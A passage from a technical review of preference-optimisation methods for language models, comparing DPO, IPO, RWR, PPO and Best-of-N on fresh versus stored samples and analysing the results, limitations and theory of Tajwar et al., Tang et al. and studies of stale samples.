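At the start of training, though, the extra term only doubles the length of the expected update and leaves its direction unchanged. This is because the stored responses came from the reference policy, which is also the starting policy, so the identity behind REINFORCE's baseline applies. The two losses diverge only once the policy has moved away from its stored samples. Plain best-of-$N$ then slows down as the policy comes to match the stored winners, while the modified loss keeps changing the policy. This timing fits what *Understanding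 Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* reported, that the negative part of DPO has its influence late in training.

If the reference policy's tokens are independent, a rough estimate from the bandit's formulas puts its average response well under 0.1 on $R_1$ and the best of ten between 0.1 and 0.2. A policy that perfectly imitated the stored winners would score about the same as the best of ten. Offline IPO finished at 0.82, far above nearly every response it had trained on. It could also move far from the reference policy because Tajwar and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05. At that setting, IPO keeps adjusting the policy until it favours the winner over the loser about 22,000 times as strongly as the reference policy does.

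Extrapolation is easy in the bandit problem, however. The reward is an average over tokens, so the policy can learn which tokens are good from a winner that contains only one or two of them, then use them in all ten positions. The good parts of ordinary-language responses are harder to combine, so a policy that moves far beyond its data is less likely to still be moving in the right direction.

The push-down term also adds information, because the model learns that nine of the ten responses were worse, whereas plain best-of-$N$ does not train on those nine at all. IPO uses even more information, since it trains on every pair among the ten, up to 45 per prompt. RWR partly controls for this, because it trains on all ten responses without pushing any down, and it still trailed IPO. Larger update steps are unlikely to explain the gain, as Tajwar and colleagues searched ten learning rates for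 each experiment, used the Adam optimiser and ran five random seeds.

Tajwar et al. ran the modified loss only on stored bandit data and didn't try it on a language model. If they had also run both versions of best-of-$N$ on fresh samples, they would have filled all four cells of the two-by-two table with a single change of loss.

### DPO against imitation of the winners

For language models, Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with Pref-FT, and also with offline RWR on the length tasks. On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter responses than the other two methods did. On Mode Length, the three performed about equally. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO improved on the reference policy's gold reward by much more than Pref-FT did.

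Besides the negative gradient, DPO differs from Pref-FT in its weight on the winner and its use of the reference policy. According to the appendix, DPO was also tuned over 20 combinations of five learning rates and four KL weights, while Pref-FT was tuned over four learning rates, which did not include the highest in DPO's range. The best of 20 runs tends to look better than the best of four even when the methods are equally good.

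Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. RWR's hyperparameter search was as large as DPO's, with five learning rates and four temperatures, and it still lost clearly on Min Length and Skew Length. But the realistic tasks don't include a version of DPO that removes only the downward push on the rejected response. The large gains there can therefore be credited only to DPO as a whole, and the main evidence that the negative gradient is responsible comes from the bandit.

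### What happened to the probabilities of winners and losers

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the probability the policy assigned to the preferred and dispreferred responses in held-out pairs. Pref-FT raised both probabilities on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, and the gap between them hardly grew. Imitating a good response also makes similar responses more likely, including somewhat worse ones.

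DPO widened the gap between winner and loser in both tasks. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the winner's probability rose and the loser's fell. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both fell, but the loser's fell further.

On AlpacaFarm, DPO earned more gold reward than Pref-FT while making the preferred responses less likely. Its gain can't have come from producing those responses more often, so it must have come from other responses that became more likely. These were better on average here, but the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that.

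Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the two tasks give different results because of how similar the paired responses are. UltraFeedback may pair an answer from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5, while both of AlpacaFarm's responses come from the same small model. A larger model can more easily raise the probability of one response and lower that of another when the two are distinct. This explanation fits the earlier account of overlapping gradients. But the tasks also differ in model size, dataset, starting policy and the source of the winners, so the comparison can't show that similarity is the cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) nevertheless cites the study among those that observed this cause.

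A bandit experiment varied only the number of prompts. Both responses in each pair came from the reference policy. When the dataset was small relative to the model's capacity, IPO raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's. As the number of prompts grew, the winner's probability began to fall too, and the lost probability went to responses outside the data. A concurrent paper had proved that this must happen when the reference policy exactly matches the distribution of winners. Tajwar and colleagues point out that their set-up doesn't meet that condition, so the fall they saw needs another explanation.

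*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) later produced the same fall by training on a single prompt with one-token responses, so the effect doesn't require a large dataset. The paper named it likelihood displacement and calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing. *DPO-Shift* found that the average log-probability of both the preferred and rejected responses also fell across an entire test set. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists about a dozen papers that report DPO driving both probabilities towards zero.

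*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which a small DPO step raises a response's probability. The response's true chance of winning must be higher than the chance implied by the current policy, which DPO treats as a reward model. When training starts, the policy implies even odds for every pair, so a response that wins one recorded comparison but would lose most others can become less likely from the start. Under this condition, lowering the probability of a preferred response is sometimes a correct update, since the label shows only that the response beat one particular rival.

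### Putting a contrastive loss on fresh samples

In the third set of experiments, Tajwar and colleagues used DPO and IPO to train the policy on fresh pairs of its own responses. They sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward, and labelled the higher-ranked response in each pair as the winner. They used IPO with the true reward for the bandit task, and DPO with the learned reward model for the length tasks.

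These are the experiments with printed scores. Higher scores are better for the bandit, and lower scores for the two length tasks. The figures in brackets give the spread, but the paper doesn't specify which measure of spread it uses.

| Method | Samples | Negative gradient | Bandit $R_1$, reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO | Stored | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
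| RWR | Fresh | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| DPO or IPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Contrastive training on fresh samples has the best score in every column, though it ties with PPO on the bandit and with stored-pair DPO on Min Length. It beats every other method only on Skew Length, where the spread for stored-pair DPO is larger than its score.

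The two DPO and IPO rows show the effect of fresh samples under a contrastive loss. Reward rises by 0.10 on the bandit, and length falls by 11.8 on Skew Length. The score doesn't change on Min Length, where stored DPO had left almost no room for improvement because no response can be shorter than zero. But training took 0.4 hours with fresh pairs, compared with 1.3 hours with stored ones.

Comparing RWR with DPO or IPO, all on fresh samples, shows the effect of changing the loss. The gains are 0.04 on the bandit, 64.5 on Min Length and 15.8 on Skew Length. Like the comparison of DPO with Pref-FT, this one changes more than the sign of one term.

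Tajwar and colleagues call the two features complementary, and the scores support that in the sense that the combination did at least as well as either feature alone. But the table has no row for stored samples with a positive-only loss, so it doesn't show whether the two gains add up, reinforce each other or partly overlap.

PPO's scores also show that these two features don't determine the ranking. PPO has both, but its responses on Min Length averaged 20.5, while DPO on stored data, which has only one, reached 1.0. PPO also sampled one response per prompt and judged it against the rest of the batch, whereas DPO compares responses to the same prompt. PPO's KL penalty adjusted during training from a fixed starting value, while DPO's KL weight was chosen from four values. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the advantage of DPO on fresh samples to a stronger and less noisy learning signal, but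 add that this version of DPO wouldn't always beat PPO.

On the length tasks, switching from stored to fresh pairs also changes the source of the labels. Stored pairs are labeled with the true preference, which depends only on length, while a learned reward model labels the fresh ones. The reward model's mistakes could hurt DPO on fresh pairs, but it can also score responses that the stored data never contained. Tajwar and colleagues say they did not study the quality of the reward model.

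The bandit avoids that problem because the true reward scores everything, but the amount of scoring differs between the fresh-sample and offline runs. According to the appendix, the fresh-sample runs used ten prompts with ten responses to each and collected new responses 100 times, for a total of 10,000 responses scored with the true reward. An offline run scores its dataset once. Some of the improvement from 0.82 to 0.92 may therefore come from extra information about the reward.

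Tajwar et al. don't report results on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback for DPO or IPO with newly sampled responses, in either the main text or the appendices. Their evidence for combining on-policy sampling with negative gradients comes entirely from the bandit and length tasks. For realistic tasks, they cite other published systems that train a contrastive loss on newly sampled responses. Those systems show that the combination can work well, but the paper doesn't use them to measure what each feature contributes.

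The paper's two abstracts describe the main finding differently. In the preprint abstract and on the project page, Tajwar and colleagues credit methods that use on-policy sampling "or" a negative gradient. The abstract in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has "and" instead. The realistic experiments support "or" because they test each feature separately, and only the small tasks provide evidence about combining the two.

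Later results give some reason to doubt that the combination is always best at full scale. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that on-policy data could be three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Tajwar and colleagues copied Zephyr's training set-up for their UltraFeedback run, so fresh samples might well have done worse than static data in the missing experiment.

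### The mode-seeking account

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects through the direction of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and an ideal policy $\pi^*$. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, penalises a policy for missing any good response, so the policy spreads its probability over all of them (mode-covering). The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, penalises a policy only for what it produces, so the policy can concentrate on a few good responses (mode-seeking). Tajwar and colleagues prove that the KL-penalised objective of RLHF is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence, as Lambert also shows. They also prove that weighted imitation of stored responses minimises a forward divergence, though its target is the reweighted data, which need not be the ideal policy. Both results are sound for those objectives. But they extend the lemma on the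 reverse divergence to RWR on fresh samples by assuming that RWR has the RLHF objective. On strictly fresh samples, RWR's gradient raises the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, with no KL penalty. The lemma on contrastive losses is weaker still. It establishes that for any policy there are some losers for which a push-down term widens the gap at least as fast as imitation alone. For the winner's probability to benefit, the gradients of winner and loser must on average not point the same way. The lemma doesn't show that a real dataset contains such losers, and the falling probability of winners on AlpacaFarm suggests that it may not. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma also doesn't show that DPO minimises the reverse divergence.

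Their theorem on speed doesn't explain the largest effects in these experiments, where fresh samples and negative gradients helped most when good responses were rare. The theorem compares single gradient steps for a policy in which every response has its own logit. If two responses both have probability $p$ and targets $q_1$ and $q_2$, a step of size $\eta$ on the forward divergence changes the log of their probability ratio by $\eta(q_1-q_2)$, and a step on the reverse divergence changes it by $\eta\,p\log(q_1/q_2)$. With targets of 0.5 and 0.1 and $p=0.3$, the reverse change is slightly larger, at $0.48\eta$ against $0.40\eta$. With $p=0.01$, it is about 25 times smaller than the forward change. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring $p$ to exceed a constant.

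Later papers treat mode-seeking partly as a drawback. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) links it to the loss of diversity in models trained to reason, which settle on one kind of solution when several would work. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reverse divergence alone isn't enough to cause this. Its analysis predicts collapse when the KL penalty is weak and the model can't represent the ideal policy. If the model can represent it, both divergences have the same minimum and differ only in the path training takes to reach it.

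## Tang et al. 2024: the same data, fresh, stored and shuffled

In Tajwar and colleagues' language-model runs, even the oldest samples were only a few updates old. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared fresh samples with a dataset fixed before training, using the same contrastive loss for both. They also saved every pair from the fresh-sample run, which they call the online run, and trained new policies on those pairs in a different order. This separates the effect of the data's content from the effect of when the policy trains on it.

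### One set of preferences, two ways to use it

The experiments start from four public datasets of prompts and labelled pairs: OpenAI's summarisation dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a platform where people judge chatbots side by side. For each task, Tang and colleagues trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. This model takes two responses together and estimates which is better. They relabelled every pair with it and treated the new labels as the truth from then on.

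The offline run trains the policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online run first uses those pairs to train a proxy preference model, which is smaller than the model that relabelled them. The policy then writes two responses to each prompt, the proxy picks the winner, and the policy trains on the resulting pair. The policy and the proxy are both T5 models with 770 million parameters. The standard online run takes 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, so it trains on 128,000 fresh pairs.

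Both runs minimise the IPO loss, but the paper gives two different targets for the gap $h$. The target in the main text is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at the standard $\beta$ of 0.1, which the policy reaches when it favours the winner about 5% more strongly than the reference does. The target in the appendix is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5, which the policy reaches when it favours the winner about 148 times as strongly as the reference does. Only the appendix version fits the paper's description of a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation, so the experiments probably used that one.

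The reference policy was trained by supervised fine-tuning on both the winning and losing responses, pooled from all four datasets. The stored responses are therefore close to what the policy generates at the start of training, which gives the offline run a better start than text from unrelated models would.

The gold model scores a policy by comparing the policy's responses to 2,048 training prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was trained online against the gold model, so a policy that wins half the time performs as well as one that had direct access to the gold model during training.

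### KL divergence as a budget

Tang and colleagues plot each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference policy. They took this set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who trained policies against a proxy reward model and measured the result with a larger gold one. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the proxy's mistakes. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

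$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts the same idea as a constraint: the policy maximises the proxy reward while its average divergence stays within a budget $K$.

The budget applies to offline training too, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on stored summaries with DPO, IPO and a third contrastive loss. With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The formula above, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these curves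 well.

Comparing policies at equal KL rules out the possibility that one method wins only because it moved the policy further. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation algorithms. Picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats (the natural-log unit of KL), so even the best of 60,000 reaches only about 10, while reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL for a similar improvement. A policy can also drift in ways that raise KL without affecting quality. The problem is smaller here because both runs use the same loss, but stored and fresh samples may still cause different amounts of this drift.

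Online training had a higher win rate than offline training at most levels of KL, and its peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The peaks are the safer evidence because comparing them doesn't depend on using KL as a measure. The difference between peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues call the overall gap statistically significant but don't name a test.

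The researchers didn't try to equalise compute, so the online run used more. Tuning was also unequal, though mostly in favour of the offline runs. The researchers varied the offline runs' learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps (up to 20,000) and pooled the results, while the online run had one fixed configuration. That configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned extensively on the summarisation task. This might have helped the online run there, but its lead was also large on helpfulness, where nobody had tuned it.

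Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, later matched more of the settings. They used DPO for both the online and offline runs, with the same starting model, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. For the online run, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the starting model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the stored pairs, and kept the best and the worst. Online DPO did better across three seeds, although they had spent much time tuning the offline version. The result supports a gap between online and offline training, but the "online" samples became less on-policy as training went on, and the best and worst of 25 may differ more than the two responses in a stored pair.

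### Replaying the online run

Fresh samples may cover a wider range of responses than a stored dataset because they come from many versions of the policy. The policy also trains on each fresh sample just after generating it. To separate coverage from timing, Tang and colleagues saved the online run's prompts, responses and proxy labels and used them as an offline dataset.

The idea comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which paired two agents on Atari games, one that played and one that only learned from the first agent's games. The passive agent usually failed, even though it trained on the same batches in the same order. But the two agents had started with different random weights. In the language-model experiment, both policies start from the same reference policy, so replaying the data in order should repeat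 every update.

Training on the stored data reproduced the run on fresh data almost exactly. Training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for much of the run. Hardware rounding differences widened the gap towards the end, but the final policies performed about equally well. However, losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply. Stored data can therefore work as well as fresh data, as long as the policy trains on each response at the point when it would have generated it.

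Next, they shuffled the saved data. This moves a pair an average of 1,333 steps from its original place in a 4,000-step run. Half of the pairs arrive too early, from later versions of the policy than the one in training. Shuffled replay did little better than ordinary offline training, even with results pooled across several hyperparameter settings, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online run.

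The shuffled and online runs use the same prompts, responses and labels, so neither wider coverage nor better labels can explain the gap between them. Performance fell visibly only when the order was substantially shuffled, which suggests that the samples need to be close to the current policy but don't have to be perfectly fresh.

### Pairs from a strong policy

To test whether the stored responses were too poor in quality, Tang and colleagues took the final policy of each online run, used it to generate both responses to every prompt, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. They then trained new policies offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps. The new policies improved slightly on the reference policy, but their win rates stayed low, far below those of the policies that generated the data.

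An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting policy produces responses A and B 49% of the time each, and C and D 1% of the time each. D is the best response and C is the second best. Every stored pair has D as the winner and C as the loser. If each response has its own logit, IPO with a target of 5 raises D's logit by 2.5 and lowers C's by 2.5. D's probability rises to 11%, but A and B still account for 89%. The policy has learned to prefer D to C, but no stored pair compares either of them with A or B. Imitating the winners would instead move all of the policy's probability to D.

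Tang and colleagues present the result as a failure of existing theory. With full coverage of the possible responses, the IPO optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats one of its responses. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that beats the strong policy half the time gains about 55 times as much weight as one that beats it a tenth of the time. The full-coverage assumption fails here, as they point out, because the strong policy hardly ever writes the kind of response that the starting policy prefers.

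However, the theory predicts less than they suggest, because the optimum reweights the reference policy. If the reference almost never produces a strong response, that response can remain rare even after a 55-fold increase. The theory does predict that any drift from the reference should raise the win rate considerably, but in the experiment drift raised it very little.

The paper doesn't report the obvious companion experiment, training with a positive-only loss on the same strong pairs. By the argument above, that loss should do well where IPO failed.

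### Better classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained with a contrastive loss can also serve as a classifier. Given two responses, it uses the sign of $h$ to pick the one whose probability has grown more relative to the reference. On the stored pairs, offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy. Online policies stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, yet they generated better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

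Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' poor accuracy to the changing training data. As soon as a policy improves on one batch, it starts to produce different responses, so it never trains for long on a fixed set of pairs. None of their policies could classify its own responses significantly better than chance.

Other experiments, none with an online run, also found that higher classification accuracy doesn't reliably mean a higher win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the two under DPO. Under IPO they found a weak positive relation, but only because larger models were better at both tasks. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training. They used a stricter measure of accuracy, based on whether the policy gives the winner a higher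 probability than the loser, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference, but further away, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Pooling checkpoints from both phases would produce the kind of weak correlation that Tang and colleagues report.

The split can also occur with fresh samples. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case in which one policy has a DPO loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 54%, while another has a worse loss of 0.78 but a better win rate of 67%. This can happen because the loss measures how well a policy ranks pairs, while win rate depends on which responses it produces.

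These findings show that improving an offline policy's classification accuracy is unlikely to improve its responses. Classification could still contribute to the online advantage. The online run gets its labels from proxy preference models, which were 70–90% accurate on their training data and more accurate than any policy of the same size. Swamy and colleagues found that the reward models that classified held-out pairs best were also best at picking good responses from a large set. Shuffled replay gives stronger evidence on whether classification explains the online advantage, since it uses the same proxy labels and still falls short under IPO.

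The stored winners also became less likely, as they did for Tajwar and colleagues on AlpacaFarm. This happened in every run, online and offline, and the fall was steepest in the offline runs. Some of this is arithmetic. Rafailov and colleagues note that if a set of responses follows the reference policy's own distribution, their average change in log-probability equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. The reference policy here learned from winners and losers together, so this applies approximately to both. If $W$ and $L$ are the average changes for winners and losers, and $\bar h = W - L$ is the average gap, then

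$$\frac{W+L}{2} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = \frac{\bar h}{2} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

The winners gain probability only while this divergence is less than half the average gap, so even at a gap of 5 they lose probability once the divergence exceeds 2.5. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first improved as the winners' probability fell, and only later declined.

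### Larger policies

Larger policies might make better use of stored data, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy preference model. For each size, they divided each method's 90th-percentile win rate by that of the online method.

On two of the three tasks Tang et al. discuss, shuffled replay closed much of its gap with online training as the policy grew. Ordinary offline training also caught up, but more slowly, and its gap might level off before it closes. Results on the third task, Chat Arena, were unclear. Tang et al. conclude that coverage explains more of the online advantage in larger models than in small ones.

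The gaps may also have narrowed because the proxy reward model stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gain less from optimisation against a given reward model, so the online run may have had less room to improve. This would narrow both gaps, but it doesn't explain why shuffled replay caught up faster. A change in the training schedule might explain that, because the larger policies trained for fewer steps and with smaller batches. Their saved data may therefore have come from more similar versions of the policy, in which case shuffling would do less damage at any model size.

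### Pairs with one side from the starting model

After rejecting most of their explanations, Tang and colleagues looked for a stored dataset that would help. They built one set of pairs by matching responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy at step 800, and a second by matching the online policy's responses at steps 800 and 4,000. The gold model labelled both sets.

Pairs that included a response from the starting policy gave much better results. The other set had higher-quality responses and a clear difference between the two sides of each pair, but did poorly. This suggests that neither quality nor contrast is enough when both responses are far from what the policy generates.

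The example with four responses suggests why. If the stored pairs compare D with A and B instead of C, the same IPO target raises D's probability to 59% rather than 11%. These pairs compare the strong response with ones the policy usually produces, and the negative gradient acts on responses that are common enough to affect the result.

However, the stronger response may not be essential. The original datasets are roughly equivalent to pairs written entirely by the starting policy, because the reference policy had trained on all of their responses. These datasets did about as well as the pairs of starting-policy and step-800 responses, and which did better varied by dataset. Closeness to the starting policy therefore explains the results better than the presence of a stronger response. Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and compare such data to the first stage of an online run.

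### The same comparison without a negative gradient

All of these experiments used a contrastive loss. To test whether the online advantage depended on it, Tang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. With these results, the study fills both columns of the two-by-two table, with shuffled replay as an extra row between stored and fresh samples.

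| Comparison | IPO | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stored data against online | Online better on all four tasks | Online better on two tasks; stored data level or slightly better on Chat Arena |
| Shuffled replay against online | Online clearly better, except on Chat Arena | Roughly equal |

Fresh samples helped under both losses, so the advantage doesn't depend on a negative gradient. The second row shows that the effect of timing does depend on the loss. The policy needed the online data under both losses, but it needed them in roughly their original order only under IPO. Tang and colleagues say that coverage may play a bigger role for Best-of-2.

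The algebra explains the Best-of-2 result. Training on a strong response from late in the run makes the policy more likely to produce it, even if the policy would hardly ever have written it before. Shuffled replay therefore converges to the mixture of all the winners from the run, whatever their order.

But that mixture should be somewhat worse than the responses from the end of a steadily improving run. Win rate against a fixed opponent is an average over responses, so if the winners' win rate climbed evenly from 20% to 60% during the run, their mixture would win about 40% of the time. Since shuffled replay roughly matched online training, the Best-of-2 run probably either made most of its progress early or changed its policy very little. If the policy changed very little, all of its samples stayed nearly fresh, and shuffling them would do little harm under any loss. Tang and colleagues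 limit their claim to the range of KL that Best-of-2 reached. A fairer test would shuffle data from two runs whose policies had changed by the same amount.

The IPO loss would also have an end point that didn't depend on order if every response had its own logit and the stored pairs linked all of the responses. Timing must therefore matter because of something this model leaves out, such as shared parameters, limited training time or missing comparisons. Missing comparisons are a plausible cause. Both responses in an online pair come from the same version of the policy, so the data rarely compare an early response with a much later one. In the original order this doesn't matter, because the policy already writes the late responses by the time it learns to rank them. After shuffling, it has to rank responses that it can't yet produce, and a contrastive loss doesn't directly teach it to produce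 them.

The evidence for the interaction is also thin. The discussion of Best-of-2 covers three datasets, and the pattern appears in all but Chat Arena, where order mattered little under either loss. The paper also leaves open whether the shuffled data for Best-of-2 came from the Best-of-2 run or the earlier IPO run. If it was the IPO run, imitation may have done well because a stronger policy had generated the responses.

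Whether fresh samples help can depend on the loss. In an image-generation experiment in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), training only on preferred images worked better with stored images than with fresh ones, with win rates of 56–81% against 40–59% on five measures. With DPO, fresh pairs did better than stored ones. The paper attributes the first result to the poor quality of the fresh images, which the model had generated in only a few steps. A model trained with a positive-only loss learns to imitate the preferred samples, whatever their quality, so it gains more from good stored data than one trained with a contrastive loss. Better stored responses could also explain why offline Best-of-2 did so well on Chat Arena.

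### Labels, late weak responses and the missing PPO run

The main comparison between ordinary offline and online training also changes the labels. The offline run uses gold labels, while the online run uses the proxy's, which become less accurate as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. The gold label is better on any one pair, which puts the online run at a disadvantage. But the proxy can label as many new responses as the policy generates, whereas the offline run has to reuse a fixed set.

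Comparing the online run with shuffled replay avoids this problem. The problem remains when comparing ordinary offline training with shuffled replay, because shuffled replay widens the coverage and also replaces gold labels with proxy labels. Under IPO, worse labels might have cancelled a gain from wider coverage. An experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that using proxy labels does little harm. They collected summaries from the starting model, had GPT-4o label them, and trained a reward model on the labelled summaries. DPO on the starting model's samples performed about the same with labels from GPT-4o as with labels from the reward model. However, the experiment covered only one summarisation task, and the samples stayed close to the reward model's training data.

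Shuffling also moves the weak responses from the beginning of the online run to later in training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues raise this possibility and test it by training on pairs from the strong final policy. Those pairs contain neither weak responses nor anything close to the starting policy, so the failure of training on them doesn't show that late weak responses are harmless. A more direct test would be to replay the online data in a random order and then finish with its last section in the original order.

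Tang and colleagues left PPO out of the comparison because it has no obvious offline version and because they wanted to avoid the complications of training a value function, which predicts future reward. They expect some of their findings to carry over to PPO, but their experiments didn't test this. PPO's tolerance for shuffled data could be different, because it has no direct equivalent of IPO's fixed-size target or paired responses.

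The study also leaves open how fresh samples help, given that they add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues object that its case for on-policy sampling rests largely on rejecting other explanations. A partial answer from Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, is that offline contrastive methods can fall behind when the stored data aren't diverse enough. Their remedy keeps the stored pairs for the contrastive loss and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to control the KL divergence. It outperformed DPO, but Swamy and colleagues point out that adding such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap with online training.

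Tang and colleagues list as limitations that they relied on public datasets and a simulated preference and didn't use state-of-the-art models. They also measured performance only on training prompts and didn't vary the quality of the starting policy. They say offline algorithms aren't bound to do worse, because an offline algorithm that keeps receiving new data from the current policy is effectively an online one.

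## How stale the samples can be under each loss

Training is faster when some machines generate responses while others update the policy, but this makes the samples stale, so developers have a practical reason to ask how old the samples can be. Several groups have varied the age of the samples in experiments. Some have done so under more than one loss, which tests whether a negative gradient changes how stale the samples can be.

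### Four losses on ageing samples

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the TL;DR task of summarising Reddit posts. Its main policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. As in Tang and colleagues' study, a large gold model relabelled the stored pairs, and a smaller reward model trained on those labels scored the policy's new summaries.

The policy generates enough responses for $N$ minibatches and takes one step on each before it generates again. With $N=1$, every sample comes from the current policy. With $N=64$, the last step of each round uses responses from 63 updates earlier, and the policy generates four times in a run of 256 steps. Every run uses about 131,000 samples, regardless of $N$.

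Under PPO, the win rate against human-written summaries was highest at $N=1$, almost as high at $N=2$, and lower as $N$ grew further. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift from the reference policy, all the runs lay on roughly the same curve, and the stale ones had moved less far along it. Staleness seems to have slowed PPO down without worsening the trade-off between win rate and drift. The study doesn't show whether longer runs would have caught up.

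They then compared the losses PPO, online DPO, Best-of-2 and RLOO at values of $N$ from 1 to 16. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline, and they modified it to work better with stale samples. PPO did best on fresh samples, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as $N$ grew, while online DPO lost far less.

The plots therefore support the paper's claim that online DPO tolerates staleness best, but only for one small model on one task, with samples up to 15 updates old. The paper also makes this claim for $N=64$, but its plots that reach $N=64$ cover only PPO and online DPO, in separate experiments. The paper doesn't print the win rates behind these comparisons.

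Best-of-2 is the most useful comparison with online DPO because it also samples two responses per prompt but has no negative gradient. It also tolerated stale samples poorly, and Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO's tolerance may come from its contrastive loss. They gave Best-of-2 a third of the learning rate because it overfitted quickly. The lower rate should have made its samples go stale more slowly, because the policy changes less per step, but it may also have slowed learning.

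How often the policy generates also limits how much it can improve by imitation. If the policy imitates its winners perfectly, two rounds of Best-of-2 are equivalent to picking the best of four samples from the starting policy, and four rounds to picking the best of 16. This limit could hold Best-of-2 back at $N=64$. But at $N=16$ there are 16 rounds, equivalent to picking the best of 65,536, so something else must explain the losses in the plotted range.

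RLOO's result makes it harder to credit the negative gradient alone. The main text describes RLOO as sampling one response per prompt, but the list of settings gives two. With two, each response's baseline is the other's reward, and the update is proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big).$$

This raises the better response and lowers the worse one by the same amount, as a contrastive loss does. If RLOO ran this way, a contrastive update was not enough to make it tolerate stale samples, although the modification may have affected the result. Online DPO also has its fading weight, which RLOO lacks.

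Stale samples hurt larger policies less. With online DPO and the same small reward model, the 410-million-parameter policy fell well short of its best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at $N=64$. A larger reward model didn't have this effect. Tang and colleagues also found that shuffled replay came closer to online training as the policy grew.

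A lag of one update, from running generation and training at the same time, hardly changed the win rate under either loss. Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a chatbot with online DPO, beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time whether the samples were fresh or one update old. With PPO, it won 53.0% of the time with fresh samples and 52.6% with lagged ones.

### DPO from offline to online

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a wider range of staleness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every $s$ updates they copied its weights to the machines that generate responses. At $s=1$ the samples are fresh. In offline training the weights are never copied, so every response comes from the starting model. The same scorer labels the responses in every run, which avoids the change of labels in Tang and colleagues' main comparison.

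A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses to open-ended instructions. The table gives accuracy on the two mathematics tests and a GPT-4 judge's scores on the two instruction benchmarks.

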